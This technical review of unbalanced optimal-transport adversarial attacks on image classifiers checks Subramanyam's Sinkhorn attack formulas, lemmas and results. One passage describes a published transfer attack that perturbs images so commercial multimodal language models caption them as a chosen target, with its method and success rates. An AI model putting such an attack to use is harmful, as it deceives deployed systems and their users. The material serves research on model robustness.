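| Distance moved | Balanced | τ = 10 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 5 pixels | 5 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| 20 pixels | 20 | 12.6 | 2.0 | 0.02 |

At τ = 0.01, a one-pixel move and a twenty-pixel move have the same price to any practical precision, as they do under L2.

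The formula also gives the price of changing a pixel's brightness on the spot. With c = 0, it becomes τ(a + b − 2√(ab)), which equals τ(√a − √b)². If nothing moves between pixels, the price for a whole image is therefore

τ Σ (√xₐ − √zₐ)².

The sum is the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the pixel values pixel by pixel. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) gives this distance as the limit for small τ and the original balanced problem as the limit for large τ when the two totals agree. If the totals differ, the optimal value grows without bound as τ rises, because no plan can match both images.

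The two-pixel example leaves open whether mass might still move in a photograph, where it has many possible destinations. The conditions for an optimal plan rule this out at small τ. If the plan moves mass from pixel 1 to pixel 2 at cost c, the marginal price of that route must be zero, which means r₁q₂ = x₁z₂·exp(−c/τ). Leaving mass in place is free, so the corresponding conditions are r₁q₁ ≥ x₁z₁ and r₂q₂ ≥ x₂z₂. Multiplying the last two and dividing by the first gives

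r₂q₁ ≥ x₂z₁·exp(c/τ).

For c = 1 and τ = 0.01, the exponential is about 2.7 × 10⁴³. If neither image has a completely black pixel, x₂ and z₁ are at least 1/255, so the right side exceeds 10³⁸. But r₂ and q₁ cannot exceed the plan's total mass, which Pham and colleagues' identity limits to the average of the two images' totals, at most 1,024 for one channel of a CIFAR-10 image. The inequality therefore cannot hold, so the optimal plan moves no mass and the optimal value of the unbalanced problem is exactly τ times the squared Hellinger distance.

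### Dimming and other changes in brightness

Unbalanced optimal transport penalizes dimming. If an attacker dims every pixel to a fraction s of its original brightness in an image of total mass M, the optimal plan moves no mass between pixels for any τ, and the penalty is τM(1 − √s)². The following table gives the penalty per unit of original mass.

| Change | τ = 0.01 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
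| Dim by 10% | 0.00003 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Dim to a thirtieth | 0.007 | 0.67 | 6.7 |
| Turn the whole image black | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |

At τ = 10, dimming an image to a thirtieth of its brightness has the same transport cost as moving all its mass 6.7 pixels under balanced transport. At τ = 0.01, the cost is lower than that of moving 1% of the mass by one pixel. Whether unbalanced transport prevents such dimming therefore depends on both τ and the radius.

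Radii used in balanced attacks are not suitable for limiting the total cost. Destroying all of x and creating all of z costs τ times their combined mass, so the total cost between two images never exceeds this amount. If x has a total mass of 1 and τ = 0.01, a ball of radius 0.1 contains every image with up to nine times the total brightness of x, including unrelated photographs. An attacker who limits the total cost must therefore reduce the radius along with τ for the limit to be meaningful.

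Even at moderate τ, the Kullback-Leibler penalty is small for slight changes spread over many pixels. In a flat grey CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.47, changing every value by up to 8/255, in any pattern, incurs a penalty of at most 0.0012τ per unit of mass. At τ = 1, an unbalanced ball of radius 0.005 therefore contains every perturbation in the usual L-infinity ball, including the chessboard and half-and-half patterns that needed balanced radii of 0.033 and 0.53.

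The penalty is much steeper near black. Raising a black pixel by 8/255 by creating mass alone incurs a penalty of 0.031τ, about 60 times the penalty for raising a pixel at 0.47 by the same amount. A penalty proportional to the missing mass, as in partial transport, would be the same for both pixels. For dimming by 10%, it would be 0.1τ per unit of mass, nearly 40 times the Kullback-Leibler penalty.

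The total cost is also not strictly a distance, because it can violate the triangle inequality. Turning an image black in one step costs τM. Dimming it to a quarter of its brightness and then turning it black costs 0.25τM per step, or 0.5τM in total. The summed costs of successive steps therefore don't bound the cost from start to finish, but PGD still stays within its budget as long as each projection measures the cost from the original image. Chizat and colleagues obtain a true distance by using a particular cost function in place of plain ground distance and taking the square root of the minimum total cost.

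### The unbalanced Sinkhorn updates

The exact problem is expensive for large images, so most methods add the entropic term η Σ Π(a,b)·(log Π(a,b) − 1). The plan then has the form

Π(a,b) = uₐ·K(a,b)·v_b, where K(a,b) = exp(−C(a,b)/η),

and the algorithm alternates two updates.

1. **Rows.** Set uₐ = (xₐ / Σ_b K(a,b)·v_b)^(τ/(τ+η)).
2. **Columns.** Set v_b = (z_b / Σₐ uₐ·K(a,b))^(τ/(τ+η)).

Without the exponent, these are the ordinary Sinkhorn updates, and each one makes its row or column sums match exactly. With an exponent below 1, each update makes only part of that correction on a logarithmic scale. As τ grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the updates approach those of balanced transport. In the earlier example with masses 0.8 and 0.2, adding the entropy term with η = 0.1 raises the mass moved only slightly, from 0.243 to 0.260.

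Multiplying every u by a constant and dividing every v by it leaves the plan unchanged in both balanced and unbalanced transport. *Sample complexity of unbalanced entropic OT* (2026) points out that this rescaling changes the dual objective only in the unbalanced problem, because the penalties there depend on u and v separately. In balanced transport, the algorithm can therefore settle on any of infinitely many equivalent pairs.

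Frogner and colleagues published these updates in 2015 and observed that they converged, but did not prove it. Chizat and colleagues extended the method to other penalties and proved convergence for a broad class of discrete problems. *Sinkhorn Divergences for Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2019) proved that, with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

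Pham and colleagues showed that each update multiplies the error by at most τ/(τ+η), where the error is the largest gap between η·log u or η·log v and its final value. An error in v changes the row sums by a limited factor, so before the exponent is applied, the error in the next u is no larger than the error in v. The exponent then multiplies this error by τ/(τ+η). The same argument applies to the column update. In a test with τ = 5 and η = 0.5, the error shrank by a factor very close to the predicted 1.1 in most updates, so the bound is hard to improve.

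The guarantee is strongest when τ is small relative to η. With τ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, about 73 updates reduce the error a thousandfold. With the same η, the bound rises to about 6,900 updates at τ = 1 and 69,000 at τ = 10. Small penalties thus give fast convergence, but they produce almost no transport when the costs are pixel distances. The actual number of updates at large τ could be much lower, since balanced Sinkhorn also converges and this bound does not cover it.

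Pham and colleagues also showed that, ignoring logarithmic factors, finding a plan whose objective value is within A of the minimum takes at most on the order of n²/A operations for n pixels. The best bound they knew for balanced Sinkhorn was n²/A². Their full bound also grows in proportion to τ and the images' combined mass, so taking τ to infinity doesn't give a better bound for balanced transport.

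In their experiments, the algorithm needed fewer updates than the theoretical number. For two artificial distributions with masses 2 and 4 on 100 points, the theoretical number was about 18 times the number needed at the loosest accuracy and about 8 times at the tightest. They found the same trend for ten random pairs of unnormalised MNIST digits, using city-block distances between pixels. They first added 0.000001 to every black pixel to avoid taking the logarithm of zero in the updates.

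The algorithm has one practical disadvantage. In balanced transport, the gap between the plan's marginals and the images shows how close the algorithm is to a solution. In unbalanced transport, the marginals are supposed to differ from the images, so the algorithm can't use the gap to decide when to stop.

### Matching features instead of pixels

A different cost matrix can change what unbalanced transport measures. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses unbalanced transport to attack multimodal language models, which take both images and text. The attacker alters a source image so that a commercial model describes it as if it were a chosen target image. The attacker has no access to the commercial model's gradients, so they optimise the change on five openly available image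 encoders and hope that it transfers to the commercial model.

An encoder turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers, called features. Jia and colleagues group the patch features of each image into ten clusters and give every cluster a mass of 0.1. The transport cost from a cluster of the attacked image to a cluster of the target is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their features, so it is low for similar content wherever it appears in the two images, such as two similar ears at opposite ends. A cost based on pixel coordinates would instead be low for a dog's ear and a patch of grass one pixel apart.

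The transport term also serves a different purpose from a Wasserstein budget, which limits the images an attacker may present. The attack minimises the term as part of its objective, to bring the attacked image's features closer to the target's. An L-infinity budget of 16/255 limits the changes to pixels.

Jia and colleagues use a base penalty of 0.2, which suits these costs. The single-move formula then gives a factor of 0.61 at a cosine similarity of 0.8 and 0.08 at a similarity of zero, so good matches keep much of their mass and poor ones lose most of it. They expected this to help because balanced transport forces every cluster to match something, even when the target has nothing similar. Their full method also adapts the penalty on the attacked image's side, making it stronger for clusters with a close match and weaker for those without one.

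They compared the versions on Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with 100 image pairs per model. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o rated the model's captions for the attacked and target images similar enough.

| Matching of local features | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 70.3% |
| Balanced transport | 82.3% |
| Unbalanced, one penalty for all clusters | 82.0% |
| Unbalanced, adapted penalties | 86.0% |

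Relaxing the marginals uniformly made no useful difference. Balanced transport had one more success in 300 attempts than the uniformly relaxed version. Adapting the penalties gave 11 more successes than balanced transport. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for adaptive penalties, especially since Jia and colleagues seem to have tuned the base penalty on the same 100 pairs. Most of the benefit came from matching local features, not from letting mass appear or vanish.

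## The unbalanced Sinkhorn attack step by step

Subramanyam's *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense* keeps the PGD loop of the balanced attacks but changes the projection. A balanced attack projects w to the nearest image inside a ball around x. Subramanyam instead chooses the image z that minimises a weighted sum of the unbalanced transport cost from x to z and the squared distance from z to w. A thesis he supervised, Chaudhuri's *Sinkhorn attacks* (2021), proposes the same kind of threat model and tests it on image retrieval as well as classification.

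### The joint objective

The unknowns are the plan Π and the attacked image z. With row sums r = Π1 and column sums q = Πᵀ1, the problem is

minimise over Π ≥ 0 and z: Σ Π(a,b)·C(a,b) + η Σ Π(a,b)·(log Π(a,b) − 1) + τ·KL(r‖x) + τ·KL(q‖z) + (γ/2)‖z − w‖².

The first four terms are the regularised unbalanced transport problem between x and z. The last term keeps z close to w, the image after the gradient step, so a larger γ preserves more of that step. The transport terms pull z towards x instead.

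This objective has no constraint on the transport cost. The weights τ, η and γ alone determine how far z ends up from x.

### The three updates

As in the balanced attack, it is easier to work with one dual variable per row and one per column. Each pixel a has a variable αₐ for the mass that leaves it, and each pixel b has a variable β_b for the mass that arrives. The plan is

Π(a,b) = exp((αₐ + β_b − C(a,b))/η).

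At the solution, rₐ = xₐ·exp(−αₐ/τ) and q_b = z_b·exp(−β_b/τ). When β_b is positive, the plan delivers less mass to pixel b than z has there, so the attack creates the difference. The plan delivers more mass than z has there when β_b is negative.

For a fixed z, the dual problem is to maximise

τ Σ xₐ(1 − exp(−αₐ/τ)) + τ Σ z_b(1 − exp(−β_b/τ)) − η Σ exp((αₐ + β_b − C(a,b))/η).

Adding (γ/2)‖z − w‖² gives a saddle-point problem, minimised over z and maximised over α and β. Setting the derivative with respect to each variable to zero in turn gives three updates.

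1. **Rows.** αₐ = (ητ/(η+τ))·(log xₐ − log Σ_b exp((β_b − C(a,b))/η)).
2. **Columns.** β_b = (ητ/(η+τ))·(log z_b − log Σₐ exp((αₐ − C(a,b))/η)).
3. **Image.** z_b = w_b + (τ/γ)(exp(−β_b/τ) − 1).

The row and column updates are the unbalanced Sinkhorn updates in logarithmic form, with αₐ = η·log uₐ and β_b = η·log v_b. The image update is new, because both images are fixed in ordinary unbalanced transport.

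Subramanyam's pseudocode uses an equivalent form of the first two updates that reuses the current row and column sums. For rows, it is

new αₐ = (ητ/(η+τ))·(αₐ/η + log xₐ − log rₐ).

### The full loop and its settings

The attack on an image x with true label y runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and take a step to get w.
2. Set α and β to zero.
3. Update α, then β, in turn, and recompute z.
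4. Stop after a fixed number of Sinkhorn iterations, subject to a check on the plan's transport cost.
5. Use z as the current image for the next gradient step, and repeat.

Subramanyam uses the same settings for all the attacks.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Weight on squared distance to w, γ | 0.5 |
| Entropic regularisation, η | 0.001 |
| Marginal penalty, τ | 0.01 |
| Size of the gradient step | 0.02 |
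| Ground distance, p | 1 (city-block) |
| PGD steps | 10 |
| Sinkhorn iterations per PGD step | 10 |
| Threshold for the plan's transport cost, ε | 0.2 |

The pseudocode updates α in even-numbered iterations and β in odd-numbered ones, so ten iterations update each of them five times.

Subramanyam's formula for the gradient step adds 0.02 times the raw gradient, but he describes the step as the fast gradient sign method, which would change every pixel by 0.02. The calculations below assume the sign step. The formula shows only the first PGD step, which starts from x. Later steps presumably start from the latest z, as in ordinary PGD.

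For a targeted attack, the attacker gives the algorithm the desired label instead of the true one. Subramanyam found that targeted attacks needed more iterations and sometimes left slightly more noise in the image.

### Checking the printed formulas

The image update above is not the one that Subramanyam prints. His version is

z_b = w_b + (τ/γ)·exp(−β_b/τ),

without the −1. The following check is an independent derivation from the objective, and it applies to the preprint's formulas. The released code, or a later version of the paper, may use different ones.

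Only two terms of the saddle-point problem contain z_b:

τz_b(1 − exp(−β_b/τ)) + (γ/2)(z_b − w_b)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives τ(1 − exp(−β_b/τ)) + γ(z_b − w_b) = 0, and solving for z_b gives the version with −1. The original objective gives the same answer without any duality. The derivative of τ·KL(q‖z) with respect to z_b is τ(1 − q_b/z_b), so the minimum satisfies

z_b = w_b + (τ/γ)(q_b/z_b − 1).

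If the plan delivers exactly z_b to pixel b, the bracket is zero, so nothing moves the pixel away from w and z_b = w_b.

The missing −1 probably comes from the dual that Subramanyam took from Pham and colleagues, who dropped the terms that depend only on the two images. Both images were fixed in their problem, so those terms had no effect on the best α and β. (The constants they drop also lack a factor of τ in print, which is harmless for the same reason.) In the attack, z is an unknown, so the dropped term τ Σ z_b affects the answer.

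Subramanyam also writes the problem as a joint minimum over α, β and z, which reverses the sign of the transport terms relative to the squared distance. Setting his printed gradient to zero would give a minus sign in the image update, but he prints a plus. The plus agrees with the saddle-point problem, so the only error in the final formula is the missing −1.

| Version | Image update | Change to z_b when β_b = 0 |
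|---|---|---|
| Derived from the objective | w_b + (τ/γ)(exp(−β_b/τ) − 1) | 0 |
| Printed update | w_b + (τ/γ)·exp(−β_b/τ) | +0.02 |
| Zero of the printed gradient | w_b − (τ/γ)·exp(−β_b/τ) | −0.02 |

For any β, the printed update makes every pixel brighter than the derived update does by τ/γ = 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, or about five of the 255 brightness steps. Over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this adds 15.7 units of brightness to a digit whose total might be 100. The offset recurs at every PGD step, so after ten steps a mid-grey pixel would be nearly 0.2 brighter even if the gradient step never changed it.

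Some evidence suggests that the code does not follow the printed formula, or at least that it rescales the result. Subramanyam varied the parameters on an example image and found that raising τ from 0.01 to 1 had no significant effect. With γ = 0.5 and τ = 1, the printed formula would add 2 to every pixel, enough to push them all past full white. He also found that lowering γ to 0.005 blurred and darkened the image, whereas the printed formula would again add about 2 to every pixel.

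The derived update is consistent with the first observation. At τ = 1, ten Sinkhorn iterations change β very little relative to τ, so exp(−β/τ) stays close to 1 and z stays close to w. The update does not obviously explain the darkening at low γ.

The pseudocode has a second slip: in the row update it divides the old α by τ, whereas Subramanyam's equation and appendix divide it by η, as do Pham and colleagues. It makes the same substitution for β. If an implementation followed the pseudocode and converged, the row sums would satisfy rₐ = xₐ·exp(−αₐ/η). This is the condition for a marginal penalty of η instead of τ, so the penalty on creating and destroying mass would be 0.001, a tenth of the stated value.

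A similar error appears in Subramanyam's alternative, which replaces the Kullback-Leibler penalties with squared differences and which he does not seem to have tested. With weight τ/2 on ‖q − z‖² and λ/2 on ‖w − z‖², the best z is the weighted average (τq + λw)/(τ + λ). He prints z = w + q/λ, which adds the delivered mass q to w. If q and w were the same image, the average would return that image, but the printed formula would brighten it.

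### One round on two pixels

In a two-pixel example, the image is x = (0.5, 0.3), and the gradient step brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, giving w = (0.52, 0.28). With the stated settings and a transport cost of 1 per unit of mass moved between the pixels, the factor exp(−C/η) is 1 for mass that stays and exp(−1000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, for mass that moves. The plan is therefore diagonal to any practical precision. The factor ητ/(η+τ) is 0.000909.

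Start with α = β = 0 and z = w.

In the row update, the sum is 1 for both pixels, so αₐ = 0.000909·log xₐ, which gives α = (−0.00063, −0.00109). The plan's diagonal entries, exp(αₐ/η), are 0.533 and 0.335. Both exceed the original pixel masses because the entropic term, which is lowest when an entry equals 1, pulls each entry towards 1 unless distance suppresses it.

The plan's column sums are (0.533, 0.335), more than z's (0.52, 0.28). The column update gives β = 0.000909 × (log(0.52/0.533), log(0.28/0.335)), or about (−0.00002, −0.00016).

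**Image.** Dividing by τ and taking exponentials gives exp(−β/τ) = (1.0022, 1.0164). The two versions of the image update then give different results.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original image, x | 0.5000 | 0.3000 |
| After the gradient step, w | 0.5200 | 0.2800 |
| Derived update, first round | 0.5200 | 0.2803 |
| Printed update, first round | 0.5400 | 0.3003 |
| Derived update, at convergence | 0.5202 | 0.2819 |
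| Printed update, at convergence | 0.5399 | 0.3011 |

The derived update leaves the image almost exactly where the gradient step put it. The printed update doubles the change to the first pixel and cancels the change to the second. This happens because τ/γ equals the gradient step size, so the offset doubles every brightening step and cancels every darkening one. An attack using the printed formula would mostly brighten pixels.

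The slip in the pseudocode makes no difference in this first round, because the old α and β are both zero. It takes effect from the second round onwards.

### The radius that nothing enforces

In the projected Sinkhorn method of Wong and colleagues, and in the capped version by Hu and colleagues, the plan contains the factor exp(−ψC), and the algorithm adjusts the multiplier ψ until the plan's transport cost matches the budget. Subramanyam's plan instead contains exp(−C/η), with η fixed, so the algorithm has no variable it can adjust to lower the transport cost when it exceeds the budget or raise it when part of the budget is unused.

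The radius appears only in the stopping rule. Subramanyam scales the plan so that its entries add up to 1, then compares its transport cost with the radius, 0.2. He writes the comparison with an entry-by-entry product of the plan and the cost matrix, presumably meaning the sum of that product's entries. He lists this check and the number of iterations as the convergence criteria but doesn't explain how they combine.

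The algorithm probably doesn't stop as soon as the transport cost falls below 0.2, because the initial plan already meets that condition and the loop would end before the first update. With α and β at zero, the initial plan is exp(−C/η), which keeps mass so close to its starting point that the average transport cost is at most about 2η, or 0.002, whatever the scale of the pixel coordinates.

An image can also pass the check after changing a lot, because the transport cost includes only the mass that the plan moves, not the mass that the attack creates or destroys. Suppose x = (0.9, 0.1) and z = (0.1, 0.9), with a cost of 1 for moving a unit between the pixels. At the stated settings, the best plan keeps about 0.32 at each pixel and moves nothing. The attack destroys the rest of the first pixel's mass and creates the rest of the second's. After normalisation, the plan is (0.5, 0.5) on the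 diagonal and its transport cost is zero, so z passes. Balanced transport would have to move 0.8 of the mass by one pixel, at a cost of 0.8, which is four times the threshold.

Dimming an image also leaves the transport plan on the diagonal, so the transport cost is zero however dark the image gets. Normalising the plan further hides the lost mass, because it divides by the mass remaining in the plan. Wu and colleagues instead make the budget proportional to the mass of the original image, which the attacker cannot change.

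A limit on created and destroyed mass would have to include the two KL penalties and use a radius that matches τ. In the swapped two-pixel example, the penalties add up to only about 0.008, so even a combined limit of 0.2 would allow the swap.

Subramanyam's objective and pseudocode also set no upper limit on pixel values, so a pixel can exceed full white. He criticises the clamping in the original balanced attack because it breaks the budget, but an implementation of his algorithm would need to clip the result or add a cap, as Hu and colleagues did.

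### What the settings imply if a neighbour costs 1

Subramanyam builds the cost matrix from pixel coordinates but gives no scale for them. If neighbouring pixels are one unit apart, moving mass between them involves the factor exp(−1000), which is so small that double-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero. The plan then becomes exactly diagonal, so the attack treats every pixel separately and limits changes only through the penalties on creating and destroying mass.

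These penalties are weak for bright pixels. Leaving aside the small effect of the entropic term, a modest change to a pixel of brightness x keeps a share

γ/(γ + τ/(2x))

of the gradient step. This is 99% for a white pixel, 98% at a brightness of 0.47 and 91% at 0.1. The projection therefore undoes only about 2% of a mid-grey pixel's change. If the gradient keeps the same sign for ten steps, that pixel ends up about 0.18 from its original value, nearly six times the common L-infinity budget of 8/255.

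By contrast, the plan cannot take mass from a completely black pixel without an infinite penalty, so q_b is zero and the derived update gives z_b = w_b − 0.02. A gradient step of 0.02 brightens the pixel from 0 to 0.02, and the projection returns it to 0. If an implementation first raised every black pixel to 0.000001, as Pham and colleagues did to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the attacked pixel would settle at about 0.001, still nearly black.

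This could explain where the changes appear in the attacked MNIST digits. Subramanyam observes that the largest errors occur only in the bright foreground and look like distortions of small patches, and attributes this local pattern to the high cost of moving mass far. But the same settings would keep the black background from changing and let the strokes change even if no mass moved, so the pattern is weak evidence of transport.

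Other results suggest that the code uses a smaller distance scale. Subramanyam reports average Wasserstein distances of 0.109, 0.360 and 0.497 for MNIST digits translated by 5%, 15% and 20%. If neighbouring pixels were one unit apart and τ were 0.01, the best unbalanced plan between a digit and a slightly shifted copy would move almost nothing, so its transport cost would be close to zero. If the image were instead one unit wide and each digit moved by the stated percentage along both axes, the balanced transport cost under city-block distance would be 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40. These values are fairly close to the reported ones, although the reported distances may come from a separate calculation with other settings.

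On that scale, moving mass to a side neighbour in an MNIST image costs 1/28, or about 0.036. Transport is then possible, but only where the brightness changes sharply. Suppose an attack darkens pixel 1 and brightens its neighbour, pixel 2. Without the entropic term, moving mass from pixel 1 to pixel 2 is worthwhile only if

(x₁/z₁)·(z₂/x₂) > exp(2c/τ),

where c is the cost of the move. With c = 1/28, the right side is about 1,260. The first pixel would have to become about 35 times darker while the second became about 35 times brighter. This can easily happen at the edge of a digit, next to a black background, but rarely in the middle of a photograph. With c = 1, the right side is about 10⁸⁷.

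The 0.2 threshold would also be very loose on this scale, because it would allow all of a digit's mass to move 20% of the image's width, or 5.6 pixels. Wong and colleagues' radius of 0.1 allows an average move of 0.1 pixels.

The parameter test doesn't settle the question. The blurring at γ = 0.005 suggests that mass moved between neighbouring pixels, which a diagonal plan does not allow. But even if the image is one unit wide, the factor for a side neighbour is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so strong blurring would be surprising. The blurring would be easier to explain if the transport cost between neighbours were about the size of η, a few thousandths at most. Squaring the distances on a unit-wide image would give a cost of about 0.0013, but the stated formula does not square them when p = 1.

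Subramanyam also reports that raising η to 0.01 severely distorted the image. This distortion need not involve transport either, because a larger η pulls the diagonal entries more strongly towards 1, which lightens dark pixels. In the first PGD step, this would add about 0.018 to a pixel with a brightness of 0.1.

### What the convergence lemmas prove

Subramanyam gives four lemmas about the updates. The first two adapt results by Pham and colleagues, and the other two extend them to the attacked image.

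Lemma 1 bounds the optimal α and β by τR. R is the sum of two terms. The first is the largest absolute logarithm of any pixel value in x or z. The second is the larger of log n and C_max/η − log n, where C_max is the highest transport cost. (The main text and the appendix both state the lemma with log η in place of the last log n, but the derivation in the appendix gives log n.) The lemma is valid for images with no black pixels, since a single black pixel has an infinite logarithm and makes the bound infinite. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so the lemma gives no finite bound for the unmodified digits.

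Lemma 2 is meant to show that α and β approach their optimal values, with the error shrinking at each update to τ/(τ+η) of its previous value, or 10/11 at the stated settings. Even if the lemma applied in full, it would guarantee only that ten updates reduce the error to 39% of its initial value.

The proof treats the target image as fixed, as it was for Pham and colleagues. In the attack, z changes between the column updates, so each update of β aims at a slightly wrong target. Including this error in the proof gives

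‖new β − β\*‖∞ ≤ (τ/(τ+η))·‖α − α\*‖∞ + (ητ/(η+τ))·‖log z − log z\*‖∞,

where stars mark the optimal values. The printed proof omits the last term. The factor of 10/11 is therefore proven for two fixed images but not for the attack.

The omission may not matter much for most pixels. If the plan delivers roughly z_b to pixel b, a small error in β_b changes z_b by about 1/γ times that error. This changes the target, which shifts the next β_b by about 0.0018/z_b times the original error. The shift is 0.4% of the original error for a pixel at 0.47, but 46% for a pixel one brightness step above black. The updates probably converge in ordinary areas of a photograph, but showing that they converge in very dark areas would need a separate argument.

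Lemma 3 bounds the error in z using the error in β. This relation holds with or without the missing −1, because a constant offset cancels when one image is subtracted from another. But the bound on the error in β comes from Lemma 2, which assumes that z is fixed, so the argument is circular when z and β are both changing.

The bound in Lemma 3 is also far too large to be useful. It contains the factor exp(‖β\*‖∞/τ), and the only limit on β\* comes from Lemma 1. For a 28 by 28 image with neighbours one unit apart, the longest city-block move has a transport cost of 54, and 54/0.001 = 54,000, so the factor could be as large as about exp(54,000). The values in the two-pixel example are much smaller, so the actual error may well be small, but the lemma doesn't show this.

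Lemma 4 bounds the gap between the optimal value of the objective and the value the algorithm reaches. It uses a result from statistical learning about estimates based on random samples, although x and w are known images and the updates involve no sampling. The bound does not depend on the number of iterations.

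## Measured strength of the unbalanced attack

Subramanyam tested the attack on four image datasets. He used Wong and colleagues' small convolutional network architecture for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. He used a pre-trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes and 64 by 64 images. He also attacked the networks that Wong and colleagues and Hu and colleagues had trained to resist their own balanced attacks.

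| Data | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Undefended | 98.89% | 1.7% |
| MNIST | Trained by Wong and colleagues | 97.28% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | Trained by Hu and colleagues | 92.77% | 4.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 94.76% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained by Wong and colleagues | 81.68% | 0.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained by Hu and colleagues | 84.38% | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Undefended | 90.13% | 0.0% |
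| Tiny ImageNet | Undefended | 61.6% | 3.35% |

The attack fools all eight networks on nearly every image. The strength of this result depends on how much the attack changed the images, and Subramanyam doesn't report the L-infinity norm, the L2 norm or the change in total brightness for any of them.

The CIFAR-10 result would be unremarkable if the attack made large changes to the images. In *Barycentric Defense*, Subramanyam and Raj ran ordinary L-infinity PGD at the usual budget of 8/255 on an undefended ResNet-18 from the same public collection, and its accuracy also fell to zero. If Subramanyam's code takes sign steps, it could change pixels by several times that budget.

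The same caution applies to the defended networks. Any network fails if the changes are big enough, so these results show that a defence failed at its own task only if the attacked images lie within the budget it was trained for. On MNIST, the attack was slightly more successful against the network trained by Wong and colleagues than against the undefended one. This may be because an unbalanced attack can change total brightness, and Hu and colleagues had already broken that defended network just by dimming the digits. Without brightness figures for the attacked images, this is a guess.

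### Run time

Subramanyam reports that his attack took 3.2 minutes to "completely break" MNIST on a Tesla V100 graphics card, compared with 43 minutes for the attack of Hu and colleagues, which makes it about 13 times faster. The break was not quite complete, since the classifier kept 1.7% accuracy.

Much of the time saving probably comes from a less demanding stopping rule. The unbalanced attack runs a fixed number of iterations, while Hu and colleagues' attack iterates until the plan very nearly satisfies the budget. A fairer comparison would stop both attacks at the same accuracy and the same measured change to the images. It would also include the dual projection and Frank-Wolfe attacks of Wu and colleagues, which Subramanyam cites but doesn't time.

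### The comparison with norm-bounded attacks

Subramanyam compared his attack with seven others on the undefended MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks. Besides L2 PGD, they were:

- Carlini-Wagner, which searches for a small change that causes a mistake instead of working within a fixed radius;
- TPGD, which pushes the network's predictions away from its predictions on the clean image;
- FFGSM, the fast gradient sign method from a random starting point;
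- MIFGSM, which accumulates gradients over several steps;
- M-DI2FGSM, which also transforms the image at random before each gradient;
- AutoAttack, a set of attacks that choose their own step sizes.

| Attack | Budget | Steps | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | L2, 0.2 | 400 | 37.93% | 27.24% |
| Carlini-Wagner | no radius | not stated | 4.25% | 10.0% |
| TPGD | L-infinity, 0.2 | 10 | 5.01% | 11.95% |
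| FFGSM | L-infinity, 0.2 | 1 | 26.64% | 12.19% |
| MIFGSM | L-infinity, 0.2 | 10 | 3.16% | 10.37% |
| M-DI2FGSM | L-infinity, 0.2 | 2 | 9.92% | 17.14% |
| AutoAttack | L2, 0.2 | not stated | 54.2% | 25.75% |
| Unbalanced | transport threshold, 0.2 | 10 | 1.7% | 0.0% |

Accuracy is lowest under the unbalanced attack in both columns, but the 0.2 in the budget column is in three different units. On a 784-pixel image, changing every pixel by 0.2 gives an L2 norm of 5.6, so the L-infinity attacks could make changes with 28 times the L2 norm allowed for the L2 attacks. This is probably why AutoAttack, usually one of the strongest attacks, comes last on MNIST. The unbalanced attack's 0.2 is part of a stopping rule and doesn't limit the size of the change.

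The competing attacks' settings also look weak. Most use a step size of 0.2, the same as the radius, so the first step already reaches the edge of the ball. For MIFGSM, each pixel's change is then −0.2, 0 or 0.2 after every step, except where pixel values are clipped at black or white. PGD normally takes steps much smaller than the radius so that it can reach values in between.

Other results from the same author suggest that well-run L-infinity attacks would have matched or beaten the unbalanced attack. With a smaller L-infinity radius of 0.17, Subramanyam and Raj reduced accuracy to 0.5% on MNIST and zero on Fashion-MNIST. Their networks had the same design and almost the same clean accuracy, though perhaps not the same trained weights. In a later table of Subramanyam's preprint, with budgets of up to 0.3, MIFGSM and AutoAttack reduce the undefended MNIST network's accuracy to 0.00%, and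 M-DI2FGSM reduces it to 0.12%.

Some of the L2 figures are hard to believe. AutoAttack should be at least about as strong as PGD at the same radius, but at a radius of 0.2 on MNIST it left 54.2% accuracy, while PGD left 37.93%. Subramanyam and Raj report 43.59% for L2 PGD at a radius of 1, so accuracy was higher under a radius five times as large. AutoAttack's figure also fell from 54.2% to zero in a second run, which is implausible if the only change was an increase in the L2 radius from 0.2 to at most 0.3. The second run may have used L-infinity, although the appendix lists AutoAttack as L2.

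The Carlini-Wagner figure for Fashion-MNIST is also suspicious because it is exactly 10.0%, the accuracy a network gets by giving every image the same label, since the ten classes are equally common. Subramanyam reports the same 10.0% for Carlini-Wagner against a network trained on his own attack. A numerical failure could produce these figures, whereas a successful untargeted attack would normally push accuracy below 10%.

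Even if all the figures are right, the comparison with the L-infinity attacks does not show an advantage for unbalanced transport. If the unbalanced attack's images all lie within 0.2 of the originals in L-infinity, an L-infinity attacker could have produced every one of them, and the gap between 1.7% and MIFGSM's 3.16% shows only that MIFGSM searched its ball badly. If some of the images lie outside that ball, the unbalanced attack had a larger L-infinity budget. Either is possible, because the preprint is unclear about details that determine the size of the changes. With sign steps and the image update derived from the objective, the changes would stay below about 0.2, but with the printed update they could approach 0.4.

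### The missing comparison with balanced attacks

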